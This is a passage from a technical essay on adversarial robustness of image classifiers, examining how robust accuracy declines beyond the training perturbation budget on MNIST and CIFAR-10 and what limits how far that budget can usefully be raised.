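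A weak attack would have missed this failure. DeepFool, an older attack that looks for a nearby decision boundary but makes little effort to find the closest point on it, left accuracy at 89.8% at a perturbation size of 0.35. One run of PGD reduced accuracy to 32.1%, and 100 runs reduced it to 13.8%. The smallest perturbations found averaged 0.508 with DeepFool and 0.326 with Croce and Hein's attack, which repeatedly moves its result back towards the original image.

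### How thresholds produce the cliff

The MNIST network is small enough for people to inspect. Its first layer has 32 filters, and Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training had left only three of them in use. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it looked at one pixel at a time and computed

ReLU(αx − β),

where x is the pixel's value, α and β are constants the network learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The filter outputs zero for every pixel darker than β/α. The later layers therefore receive three copies of the digit, each cut off at a different brightness.

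Suppose, with invented numbers, that α = 2 and β = 0.64, which puts the threshold at 0.32. An attacker with a budget of 0.30 can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.30. The filter computes 2 × 0.30 − 0.64 = −0.04 and outputs zero, as it did before the attack. With a budget of 0.35, the filter outputs 0.06, so the change passes through the filter.

One such pixel matters little, but most of a digit's 784 pixels are black. Take a digit with 600 black pixels and 100 white ones, and let the attacker brighten the background and darken the strokes as far as the budget allows:

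| ε | Total output from the background | Total output from the strokes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 76 |
| 0.35 | 36 | 66 |
| 0.40 | 96 | 56 |

The strokes fade gradually over the whole range. The background contributes nothing until ε passes 0.32, and by 0.40 it outweighs the strokes.

It makes sense for the threshold to settle slightly above the training budget of 0.3. A threshold below 0.3 would let training attacks through. A much higher one would protect black pixels no better during training, and it would weaken the signal from white pixels darkened to 0.7, because the filter would subtract a larger β. This would explain why so many digits fail between 0.3 and 0.35, although it doesn't prove that the thresholds alone are responsible. When Mądry and colleagues built similar features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled those networks on every test digit.

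Thresholds block small changes to many pixels, but they should offer little protection against an attacker who can change a few pixels a lot. Croce and Hein found that the average ℓ1 size of the perturbations needed to fool the network was 3.36 for the adversarially trained network and 6.04 for an ordinary one, so training for ℓ∞ had made the network easier to attack in ℓ1. Under ℓ2 the two were almost equal, at 1.12 and 1.00. Thresholds also help explain why PGD overestimated the network's ℓ2 robustness so badly, since a pixel below every threshold has a gradient of zero.

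Part of the steepness comes from MNIST itself. The ordinary network's accuracy also falls sharply, from 91.9% to 12.8%, as the budget triples from 0.03 to 0.09. The adversarially trained network's accuracy falls by nearly the same amount, from 91.1% to 11.7%, as the budget grows by only 40%, from 0.25 to 0.35. Adversarial training moved the decline to much larger perturbations and made it steeper relative to the budget.

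The result is similar on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, mostly on black backgrounds. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a network with two convolutional layers at a budget of 0.1 and attacked it with 20-step PGD. Its accuracy was 86.0% without an attack, 73.0% at 0.1 and 8.4% at 0.2, which makes K(2) 11%. Two budgets are too few to show whether accuracy dropped just past 0.1 or fell gradually between 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule concludes that robustness does not transfer from one budget to another, which holds for this network but is too strong for CIFAR-10.

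### The slope on CIFAR-10

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues tested several training methods at 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. All the networks below were trained at 8/255 and use ResNet-18, a modest design. The attack is GAMA, a gradient method run for 100 steps.

| Dataset and method | No attack | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | K(1.5) | K(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
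| CIFAR-10, FAT | 84.4% | 48.4% | 29.4% | 15.2% | 61% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, ATES | 84.3% | 49.1% | 29.4% | 14.7% | 60% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, standard PGD training | 81.1% | 49.0% | 30.8% | 15.8% | 63% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 80.5% | 49.6% | 33.3% | 19.3% | 67% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, AWP | 80.5% | 50.1% | 33.5% | 19.7% | 67% | 39% |
| CIFAR-100, standard PGD training | 57.4% | 24.8% | 13.5% | 7.4% | 54% | 30% |
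| CIFAR-100, AWP | 58.8% | 25.5% | 14.7% | 8.7% | 58% | 34% |

An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network keeps about two thirds of its robust accuracy at one and a half times its training budget, and about a third at twice the budget. This loss is substantial but gradual. With standard adversarial training at a budget of 8/255, accuracy falls almost linearly from 81% on unperturbed images to 16% at 16/255. It drops by 4.0 percentage points per 1/255 up to 8/255, 4.5 points from there to 12/255, and 3.8 points from 12/255 to 16/255.

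The relative failure rate rises from 0.5 inside the training budget to 0.9 and then 1.3. Most of this increase occurs because fewer pictures remain, so a constant number of failures is a larger share of them. The absolute failure rate just past 8/255 is only about 13% above its average inside the budget.

A separate CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein trained adversarially has results at more closely spaced perturbation sizes. Its accuracy is 65.5% at 2/255, 48.9% at 4/255, 34.6% at 6/255, 23.3% at 8/255 and 14.4% at 10/255. Accuracy falls without a sudden jump in this range, and each step removes a slightly larger share of what was left (25%, 29%, 33% and 38%).

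#### Equal scores with different headroom

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the five CIFAR-10 methods score within 1.7 points of each other. At 16/255, AWP's accuracy is a third higher than ATES's. As with the hypothetical models A and B, the networks that are most accurate on unaltered images are the least accurate at large budgets.

The training methods may explain this. FAT and ATES stop the training attack early on some pictures, so these networks often train on perturbations weaker than the budget allows. AWP, by contrast, makes training harder by perturbing the network's weights as well as the pictures. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures, had a similar effect to weaker attacks in one case. When Addepalli and colleagues applied a strong form of it to a larger AWP network, accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 85.4% to 87.4%. Robust accuracy fell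 from 56.3% to 52.6% at 8/255 and from 23.7% to 19.4% at 16/255, so K(2) fell from 42% to 37%.

Galloway and colleagues suspected that the accuracy of large networks would fall more steeply, because they have enough capacity to fit one threat model closely. They found that the more a network underfitted the data, the more gradually its accuracy declined. Their four-layer CIFAR-10 network, with 0.4% as many parameters as that of Mądry and colleagues, was more accurate than the larger one at budgets above 40/255. Many images are hard to recognise at those budgets, so the advantage has little practical value. The AWP results show the opposite trend, since K(2) is 39% for ResNet-18 and 42% for the larger network, and on CIFAR-100 it rises from 34% to 38%.

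Measurements from 2026 confirm that robust accuracy at the stated budget does not determine how robust a model is beyond it. Two of the CIFAR-10 models of Scionis and colleagues, C1 and C18, have robust accuracies of 51.2% and 51.5% at 8/255, but the average smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification is 11% larger for C1. Part of that difference could come from perturbations within the budget.

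#### Attackers without the weights

How quickly robust accuracy falls as the budget grows depends heavily on the attack. Addepalli and colleagues also tested the network with standard training against one-step perturbations computed on a different network. Its accuracy was 78.9% at 8/255, 77.2% at 12/255 and 74.4% at 16/255. It therefore kept 94% of its robust accuracy when the budget doubled, compared with 32% under GAMA.

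There is less evidence on ImageNet. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested robust ImageNet classifiers against attackers who lack the classifiers' weights. Large increases in the perturbation budget did not make robustness collapse, and only one attack, TREMBA, exceeded a 30% success rate even at extremely large budgets. Running five times as many iterations raised the success rate of a typical attack only from 10.5% to 12.7%.

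These results are somewhat reassuring for a company that keeps its weights secret. They are weak evidence about headroom as measured here, because the true curve is defined by the best possible perturbation at each ε, and these attacks were far from finding it on CIFAR-10. The white-box ImageNet curves of Scionis and colleagues do fall past 4/255, and at different rates, as the crossing of I1 and I3 showed. Calculating K(1.5) and K(2) for ImageNet would require accuracies at 6/255 and 8/255 under attacks as strong as theirs.

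### What the training loss rewards

A natural explanation for a cliff is that training has no reason to push decision boundaries any further than ε₀. Galloway and colleagues worked this out for a linear classifier with weights w. Let d be the distance from a training point to the boundary, counted as negative if the classifier gets the point wrong. Ordinary training minimises log(1 + e^(−‖w‖d)), which is large for points on the wrong side and close to zero for points far out on the right side. The worst perturbation of size ε moves the point straight towards the boundary and reduces d by ε. The adversarial loss is therefore

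log(1 + e^(−‖w‖(d − ε))).

This is the same loss curve shifted by ε. A point must now be a distance ε further from the boundary to get the same low loss. The length of the weight vector, ‖w‖, controls how quickly the loss fades after that. With ε = 1:

| Distance from the boundary | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with ‖w‖ = 5 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| Loss with ‖w‖ = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

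With large weights, moving the boundary from 1 to 1.5 lowers the loss by 0.61, while moving it from 2 to 3 lowers it by less than 0.01. Training still benefits a little from moving the boundary beyond ε, but the benefit soon becomes negligible. With small weights, the benefit extends to much greater distances. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, should therefore make accuracy decline more gradually past ε, and Galloway and colleagues saw this in a linear classifier that told threes from sevens.

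A linear classifier has a single flat boundary, so it can't fit that boundary around individual points. A deep network's boundaries can curve around individual points, so training can leave them just outside the budget wherever that makes the rest of the task easier. Measurements on MNIST are consistent with this. The smallest perturbation that changes the prediction averages 0.326, only 9% above the training budget, and most digits are close to that average.

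Durgule provides further support from Fashion-MNIST. A second network, trained at 0.2, performed almost the same as the first under attack at 0.1. After 20 steps, the two networks had average losses of 0.39 and 0.44 and robust accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%. At 0.2, their accuracies differed by 60 points, so good performance at 0.1 gave almost no information about performance at twice that budget.

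The same explanation fails on CIFAR-10, at least for test images. If decision boundaries clustered just outside the 8/255 budget, far more images would fail between 8/255 and 12/255 than in an equally wide interval inside the budget. Only slightly more fail on CIFAR-10, and no more fail on CIFAR-100. The standard CIFAR-100 network loses 4.1 points of accuracy per 1/255 inside the budget and 2.8 just outside it.

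### Pictures that training fails to protect

The CIFAR-10 curve slopes steadily through the training budget, ε₀ = 8/255, because pictures vary widely in their distance from the decision boundary. The network with standard adversarial training classifies 81% of unaltered pictures correctly but only 49% at 8/255, so about two in five of its correct answers don't survive the attack it trained against. Training did not push the boundaries around those pictures out to 8/255, and they remain at distances such as 1/255, 3/255 or 7/255. Some other pictures are easy to classify, and their boundaries end up far beyond the budget.

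If this is right, networks that protect nearly all their correct answers up to ε₀ should fall more steeply beyond it:

| Dataset | Correct answers that survive at ε₀ | K(2) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 89% | at most 13% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 60% | 32% |
| CIFAR-100, standard training | 43% | 30% |

The table roughly fits, since the two networks with few unprotected pictures lose nearly all their accuracy by twice the budget, while the other two keep about 30%. But CIFAR-100 leaves many more pictures unprotected than CIFAR-10, and its accuracy falls no more gradually past the budget, so the relation is loose at best. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST also both have dark backgrounds that a threshold can shield, so their steep decline could come from thresholding and have little to do with how many pictures training protects.

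Testing a colour-image network that keeps most of its correct answers under attack would help to distinguish these possibilities. The best candidate is the Bartoldson network, which leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. At 8/255 it keeps 79% of its correct answers, which is closer to the Fashion-MNIST result than to that of the CIFAR-10 network in the table. Inside the budget, it loses only 2.5 points of accuracy per 1/255. If that rate continued, its accuracy would fall from 74% at 8/255 to about 54% at 16/255, a K(2) of 73%. Its accuracy would fall much further if its decision boundaries are concentrated just outside 8/255, and the leaderboard score is consistent with either outcome.

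C4 and C19 do slightly better than the older C6 at 8/255 but have smaller average distances to the decision boundary. This hints that boundaries are gathering just outside the budget. If the pattern is general, progress on the benchmark could come partly from moving boundaries there from just inside the budget, which would raise scores and make the curves steeper. Three networks are too few to establish this.

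### Max-margin training

If a single fixed ε suits neither the easy pictures nor the hard ones, a trainer can choose a different ε for each. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *MMA Training*, where MMA stands for max-margin adversarial. The margin of a picture is its distance to the decision boundary, which is the r(x) of the robustness curve. For each training picture that the network gets right, the method does the following:

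1. Search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
2. Lower the loss at that point, which lies on the boundary, so that the boundary moves away from the picture.
3. Repeat as training continues, with a larger perturbation each time the margin has grown, up to a chosen maximum.

Pictures that the network gets wrong receive ordinary training until it gets them right.

Ding and colleagues also analysed how training at a fixed ε affects the margin. If a picture's margin is larger than ε, training raises a lower bound on the margin. If the margin is smaller than ε, training raises only an upper bound, so the margin itself need not grow. For example, if a picture has a margin of 3/255 and the network trains at 8/255, the training attack moves the picture well past the boundary. The network learns to reduce the loss at that distant point, which may or may not move the nearest part of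 the boundary. On the test set, two in five of the standard CIFAR-10 network's correct answers have margins smaller than ε, which is one possible reason their distances to the boundary remain so scattered.

Margin training should help most past the usual budget, because it keeps rewarding distance from the decision boundary after a fixed-ε loss has become negligible. Risse and colleagues compared small CIFAR-10 networks, including one trained with a related method that combines adversarial training with a penalty on small margins, which allows a rough check. When the budget doubled from 4/255 to 8/255, the network with plain adversarial training kept a quarter of its accuracy, and the network with the margin penalty kept 43%.

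## Training for a larger budget, and where the right answer changes

A cipher designer who wants a larger security margin adds rounds and accepts a slower cipher. The simplest equivalent for a classifier is to train it at a larger budget than the one its developers claim it withstands. If they train at 12/255 and claim 8/255, training includes perturbations up to 50% larger than any the claim covers. This increases the margin but lowers accuracy, and beyond some budget the perturbation changes what the picture shows.

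### Training above the tested budget

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained a CIFAR-10 network at every whole step from 1/255 to 12/255 and attacked each one at a range of budgets with 20-step PGD. These are the results for four of their ResNet-18 networks:

| Training budget | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
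|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 88.8% | 77.9% | 56.4% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| 4/255 | 88.1% | 79.1% | 65.5% | 36.2% | 15.5% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 76.7% | 68.5% | 48.8% | 31.2% |
| 12/255 | 83.5% | 71.0% | 65.2% | 52.5% | 39.3% |

The network trained at 4/255 was the most accurate against attacks at 2/255, and the one trained at 8/255 was the most accurate against attacks at 4/255. Accuracy against attacks at 8/255 was still rising at the largest training budget, 12/255. In a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, this accuracy peaked at a training budget of 10/255 and then fell slightly. Sridhar and colleagues recommend "overdesigning", or raising the training budget until accuracy under the expected attack stops improving. They describe the best training budget as slightly larger than the attack's, though for attacks at 2/255 and 4/255 it was twice as large.

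If the developers claim robustness at 8/255 in both cases, raising the training budget from 8/255 to 12/255 increases K(1.5), the share of robust accuracy that remains at 12/255, from 64% to 75%. Accuracy falls by only 1.1 points on unaltered pictures, but by 5.7 points at 2/255. The two accuracy curves cross near 6/255, so training for the larger budget trades some accuracy at small budgets for accuracy at large ones.

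The same change also lowers accuracy on unattacked images. On a version of the test set with common corruptions such as noise and weather effects, the network trained at 8/255 averaged 75.5% and the one trained at 12/255 averaged 69.4%. The best average, 82.0%, came from training at 2/255.

PGD with 20 steps is a fairly weak attack, and the gain at 8/255 is only 3.8 points, so a stronger attack could change which training budget looks best.

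### What doubling the budget costs

Addepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks at 16/255, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10, and attacked them with the stronger GAMA method. The numbers in brackets are changes in percentage points compared with training at 8/255.

| Method | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | K(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 64.9% (−16.2) | 46.7% (−2.4) | 26.7% (+11.0) | 57% |
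| FAT | 75.3% (−9.1) | 47.7% (−0.7) | 22.9% (+7.8) | 48% |
| AWP | 71.6% (−8.8) | 40.9% (−9.2) | 15.9% (−3.7) | 39% |
| TRADES | 75.3% (−5.2) | 35.6% (−14.0) | 10.1% (−9.2) | 28% |

With standard training, the network keeps 57% of its robust accuracy when the budget doubles from 8/255 to 16/255, up from 32%, but it classifies a fifth fewer unaltered pictures correctly. FAT gives a better trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unaltered pictures. TRADES and AWP became less accurate even at 16/255, the budget they had trained for.

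Addepalli and colleagues blame a conflict in the training objective. At 16/255, an attack can make an image of a frog look partly like a deer, but training still requires the network to classify it as a frog. This conflict explains the loss of ordinary accuracy, but not why only two of the four methods got worse at 16/255, since all four face it.

The usual budgets may already be difficult for adversarial training. In *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, Xing, Song and Cheng looked for the budget at which adversarial training stops behaving like ordinary training. Their marker was the largest ε at which the adversarial training loss is no higher than an ordinarily trained network's loss on unaltered test images. This was about 48/255 on MNIST, 4.9/255 on SVHN (photographed house numbers), and 0.5/255 on CIFAR-10.

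The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is 1.6 times this threshold, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 16 times the threshold. Because the threshold depends on the network and the amount of data, Xing and colleagues treat it as a diagnosis, not a recommended budget. Still, these ratios fit the fact that training for larger budgets has reduced accuracy much less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

### When training collapses

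The first attempt to train for a larger budget on MNIST failed. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) retrained the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. At 0.3, the network classified 98.2% of unaltered digits correctly and 91.1% under attack. At 0.4, both figures were 11.35%. Ones make up 1,135 of the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set, so the network had evidently learned to answer "1" to everything. The run at 0.7 ended at 10.28%, the share of sevens. Sharma and Chen concluded that this network could not train successfully above 0.3.

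The obstacle turned out to be the starting point. Networks normally start training from random weights. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, also found that training from random weights stalled above about 0.35. They then took a network that had already trained at 0.3 and trained it at 0.4 for five more passes through the data:

| MNIST network | No attack | 0.3 | 0.4 |
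|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.3 | 98% | 91% | 15% |
| Trained at 0.3, then at 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% |

Raising the budget by 0.01 per pass, starting from zero, worked equally well. To see why, Shaeiri and colleagues plotted the loss along a straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. At large budgets, the loss did not fall steadily along the line from random weights, so ordinary gradient steps could easily miss the solution. The loss had a much simpler shape along the line from an already robust network.

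Headroom on MNIST thus seemed to have almost no drawback. If the developers still claimed only 0.3, the network would keep 96% of its robust accuracy at 0.4, instead of 16%, and lose no accuracy on unaltered digits. Attacks with 1,000 or more steps did not lower the result much. Certified training, which optimises a provable bound, has reached the same budget. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues examined an MNIST network with 87% certified accuracy at 0.4 in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020).

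The method of Shaeiri and colleagues had a much worse trade-off on CIFAR-10. Further training at 16/255 raised accuracy at that budget from 18% to 32%, and accuracy at 8/255 from 53% to 56%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 87% to 75%. After further training at 32/255, the network classified only 33% of unaltered pictures correctly.

Addepalli and colleagues later compared several methods, each tuned to about 80% accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy at 16/255 was 17.8% with the better starting weights and 18.2% with standard training. Those weights made it possible to train with large budgets, but in this comparison they did not improve the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unaltered images.

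### No classifier survives a budget of 0.5

Shaeiri and colleagues also trained an MNIST network with a perturbation budget of 0.5. When they attacked it at that budget with the same PGD settings they had used in training, it scored 80%, which cannot be its true accuracy against attacks of that size.

With that budget, an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square. The classifier gives that square some label, and every picture with a different label then counts as broken. Robust accuracy at 0.5 can't exceed the share of the most common class:

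ρ(0.5) ≤ max_y (share of test pictures with label y).

On the MNIST test set this limit is 11.35%, and on CIFAR-10, with ten equally common classes, it is 10%. A score of 80% on MNIST means the attack failed to find existing errors on at least 6,865 of the 10,000 digits. The successful attack needs no gradient and only one query, since the attacker submits the grey square.

Shaeiri and colleagues recognised the problem and tried stronger attacks. With 1,000 smaller steps, accuracy fell to 30%. When they used 2,000 steps and followed the gradient itself instead of only its sign, accuracy fell to between 14% and 20%, which is still above the limit. Their plots of the loss showed signs of gradient masking at 0.5 but not at 0.4.

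The network had learned to defeat the particular search used in training, which is why Carlini and colleagues warn against testing with only the training attack. At a budget of 0.5, the error is obvious because simple arithmetic gives the highest possible score. A false score at a smaller budget would be harder to spot.

### How far apart the classes are

A similar argument gives limits below 0.5. If two pictures with different labels are a distance D apart, the picture halfway between them is D/2 from each. A classifier can give that halfway picture only one label, so no classifier can be robust on both originals at a budget of D/2.

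Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two training images from different classes, after excluding a few images that were very noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 27/255 | 8/255 |
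| SVHN | 0.094 | 12/255 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet, selected classes | 0.180 | 23/255 | 4/255 |

Yang and colleagues also proved that a perfect classifier exists for perturbations up to r, half the minimum distance between classes. The classifier scores each class by dividing the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class by r, then picks the class with the lowest score. An unaltered picture scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. A perturbation of size r changes each score by at most 1, so the right class scores at most 1 and the others at least 1. If the perturbation is smaller than r, the right class always has the lowest score.

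They conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on these datasets, and they attribute the losses to current training methods. On this view, a CIFAR-10 network could in principle be perfectly accurate at 8/255 and stay so up to more than three times that budget.

The proof assumes that the classifier knows every member of every class, including pictures nobody has taken yet. A real network has only its training set, and a new picture of a frog may be closer to a deer in that set than to any frog in it. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls this misalignment. It accepts that the classes are further apart than the usual budgets, but this separation does not give a real network the knowledge the proof assumes.

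The more serious limitation is that the measurement covers only distances between photographs in the dataset, while an attacker can make any picture. The nearest photograph of a deer may be 54/255 away from a photograph of a frog even though a much smaller change would make the frog look like a deer. The classifier in the proof would still label the changed picture "frog", and the usual test would count that as correct, although the right answer would now be "deer".

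### Perturbations that people notice

Tramèr and colleagues studied pictures of this kind, called invariance-based examples. The change to the picture alters the right answer but not the network's answer, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. They started with 100 MNIST digits and guided the changes to each by finding the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They also made some examples by hand. An attack counted as successful if more than 70% of the people asked agreed on a new label.

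| ℓ∞ budget | Label changed, automated | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The brightness values may explain why 0.4 is so much worse than 0.3. At 0.3 an attacker can draw a new stroke at brightness 0.3 and fade the old ones to 0.7, so the original digit still stands out. At 0.4 the values are 0.4 and 0.6, so the new stroke is much closer in brightness to the old ones.

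The network with a certified accuracy of 87% gave the same label as people on only 60% of the automated examples at 0.4 and 12% of the handmade ones. Its certificate is valid, but it guarantees the original label even where people see a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues found that the more robust a network was in the usual sense, the more often its labels differed from people's on such pictures. Even networks trained for budgets below 0.1 did worse on these pictures than ordinary networks.

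These results limit the score that a classifier should get on the standard test. If an attacker changes a 3 so that people see a 5, a classifier that always agrees with people answers "5", and the test marks it wrong because the original label was 3. On these 100 digits, such a classifier would score at most 74% at a budget of 0.3 and at most 12% at 0.4.

The 90% accuracy of Shaeiri and colleagues' network at 0.4 is therefore far too high for a network that responds to what people see, and its added robustness on MNIST consists mostly of ignoring visible changes. Even the network of Mądry and colleagues, at about 88% for a budget of 0.3, seems to exceed the ceiling, though a sample of 100 digits leaves several points of uncertainty. A steep fall in accuracy between 0.3 and 0.4 isn't a fault in itself, because the ideal classifier's accuracy also falls there. The actual network's fall may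 still be a fault, since the images that fool it need not be the ones that change a person's answer.

A distance aligned with human judgement would solve this problem, but finding one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if, for any picture x, every picture with the same label is closer to x than any picture with a different label. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every picture correctly, by choosing the label of the nearest example. The ℓ2 norm isn't aligned. In one of their ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the picture by the same ℓ2 distance as adding random noise that leaves the bird easy to recognise.

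### What people see at 8/255

On CIFAR-10, attacks at the nominal budget of 8/255 already change some pictures enough that their labels no longer fit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran AutoAttack at this budget against their record network and showed people the pictures that fooled it. From this small study they estimated that people would score about 90% on the attacked test set. The other 10% or so were pictures that no longer fitted their original labels, such as a horse that people did not recognise as one.

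The network scores about 74%. If the estimate is right, about 10 of the 26 points it loses come from pictures whose labels don't fit, and only about 16 are errors a person would avoid. The scaling law for larger networks also levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues take this agreement as support for a limit near 90% and argue that attacks should produce only pictures that still fit their labels.

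The 90% figure is best read as an upper limit on human robust accuracy at 8/255. The true value may be lower because AutoAttack is designed to fool the network, not people. On MNIST at 0.4, handmade attacks changed the label more than twice as often as automated ones, but none of these studies ran a comparable handmade attack on CIFAR-10.

Addepalli and colleagues are more optimistic, treating changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible and assuming that they never alter the correct label. They say the label changes for some pictures at 16/255 and for many at 32/255, so robustness at 32/255 has no practical relevance. The disagreement about 8/255 may arise because Bartoldson and colleagues attacked an unusually robust network. Earlier work on ImageNet found that pictures made to fool a robust network fool people more easily.

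A simple model that Addepalli and colleagues analyse shows how this can happen. Each input has one strong feature, +1 or −1, that matches the label with a probability of, say, 90%. It also has many weak features, each mostly noise with an average of α times the label. With 900 weak features and α = 0.1, a classifier that averages the weak features is right more than 99% of the time. But an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can shift every weak feature's average from 0.1 to −0.1 times the label, which makes the classifier wrong more than 99% of the time. The attacker doesn't need to change the strong feature, which is the one a person would look at.

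A robust classifier relies on the strong feature and is right 90% of the time. To fool it, an attacker has to change the strong feature, which also changes what a person sees. By this reasoning, as networks become more robust, more of the attacks that defeat them will change the right answer, and robust accuracy measured against the original labels will become less meaningful.

The budget at which the right label changes also varies between pictures, so no single ε marks the end of the useful range for a whole dataset. Addepalli and colleagues show high-contrast pictures that remain recognisable at large budgets and low-contrast ones that don't. The grey-square argument explains part of this. If all the values in a picture lie between 0.3 and 0.7, a budget of 0.2 is enough to erase it, while erasing a picture with pure black and pure white takes 0.5. Many SVHN pictures have low contrast,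 so in their *Supplementary Material*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues halve the budget they consider imperceptible for that dataset, to 4/255.

### Treating label-changing pictures separately

If perturbation changes the correct label for some pictures, the training method could stop requiring the old one. Addepalli and colleagues do this with oracle-aligned training, where "oracle" means the label a person would give. Asking people during training would be far too slow, so they use substitutes for human labels.

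Training starts with attacks at 4/255 and gradually raises the budget to 16/255. Up to 12/255 it works like ordinary adversarial training. Above that it alternates between two kinds of batch:

- For pictures that should keep their label, the attack raises the loss but pays a penalty for changing how the picture looks. The penalty is LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on a network's internal features. The network must give the same answer as for the original.
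- For pictures that may have changed label, an ordinary attack looks for a perturbation at a budget at least as large as the current one, then scales it back. The target is a mixture of the network's answers for the original and for the more heavily perturbed version.

By the end of training, the mixture gives 80% of the weight to the prediction for the original image and 20% to the prediction for the heavily perturbed version. Suppose the network rates the original 90% frog and 2% deer, and the heavily perturbed version 30% frog and 60% deer. The target for the picture in between is then 78% frog and about 14% deer, which allows the network to be less confident in frog while still rating it the most likely class.

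Some of the improvement comes from the gradual increase in the budget, as a comparison in the *Supplementary Material* makes clear. All three ResNet-18 networks trained up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 throughout | 71.6% | 47.6% | 25.9% |
| Budget raised gradually | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% |
| Raised gradually, with separate treatment | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% |

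Raising the budget gradually recovers 5.5 points of accuracy on unaltered pictures and lowers accuracy at 16/255 by one point. The separate treatment recovers another 3.1 points and lowers accuracy at 16/255 by a further 2.2. The 2.2-point drop could be desirable if the extra errors are on pictures whose correct label has changed. In support of this, accuracy under the square attack, which tends to leave the label intact, fell by only 0.9 points. But no person checked the labels, and the method uses the network's own predictions in place of human labels, so the network's errors would carry over into its training targets.

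The square attack is also weaker than GAMA in general, so it is hard to tell how much headroom any of these networks has. A network trained with AWP at 8/255 has 19.7% accuracy at 16/255 under GAMA and 27.2% under a combination of two attacks that don't use gradients. The 7.5-point gap could come from images whose original label is no longer correct, or from errors that the weaker attacks missed.

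Oracle-aligned training still comes closer than the other methods here to adding rounds. Its gains over AWP are modest but appear at every budget tested. On WideResNet-34-10, it raised accuracy from 56.3% to 58.5% at 8/255 and from 23.7% to 26.9% at 16/255, so K(2) rose from 42% to 46%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was almost the same, at 85.3% against 85.4% for AWP. The network also did better in norms it had not trained for. Under ℓ2 perturbations of size 1, for example, its accuracy was 34.5% against 28.9%.

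### How much room is left

On MNIST there's hardly any room to train above the nominal budget, because larger perturbations can change the right answer. People already see a different digit in about a quarter of cases at 0.3 and in most cases at 0.4. Half the distance between the classes is 0.37, and a perturbation of 0.5 can turn every digit into the same grey square.

CIFAR-10 has more room, but nobody knows exactly how much. The grey-square limit of about 128/255, 16 times the nominal budget, is far too high because most pictures are unrecognisable long before that. The distance between classes suggests a limit of 27/255, or 3.4 times the nominal budget, but this ignores pictures that an attacker could create. Judging by what people see, roughly a tenth of the labels may already be wrong at 8/255, and many are wrong by 32/255. It makes sense to measure headroom up to 12/255 or perhaps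 16/255, particularly for high-contrast pictures. Beyond that, a robustness curve increasingly mixes the network's mistakes with correct responses to a changed picture.

Adding rounds to a cipher never causes this problem. Extra rounds in AES would change the encrypted text, but anyone with the key would still recover the same message, however many rounds there were. The designer can keep adding rounds for as long as users will tolerate the delay. Training a classifier at ever larger budgets, however, eventually teaches it to give wrong answers that the standard test counts as correct.

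## What robustness past the budget would signify

Researchers have often compared adversarial robustness with cryptography, usually to point out how far behind it is. Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, listed proofs as "required" in cryptography and "common" in system security. For adversarial machine learning the entry was "making progress?" Carlini, in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, credits Evans with a comparison of attack success rates:

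| Field | Attack success rate | Broken if the rate reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| System security | 2⁻³² | 2⁻²⁰ |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹ | 2⁰ |

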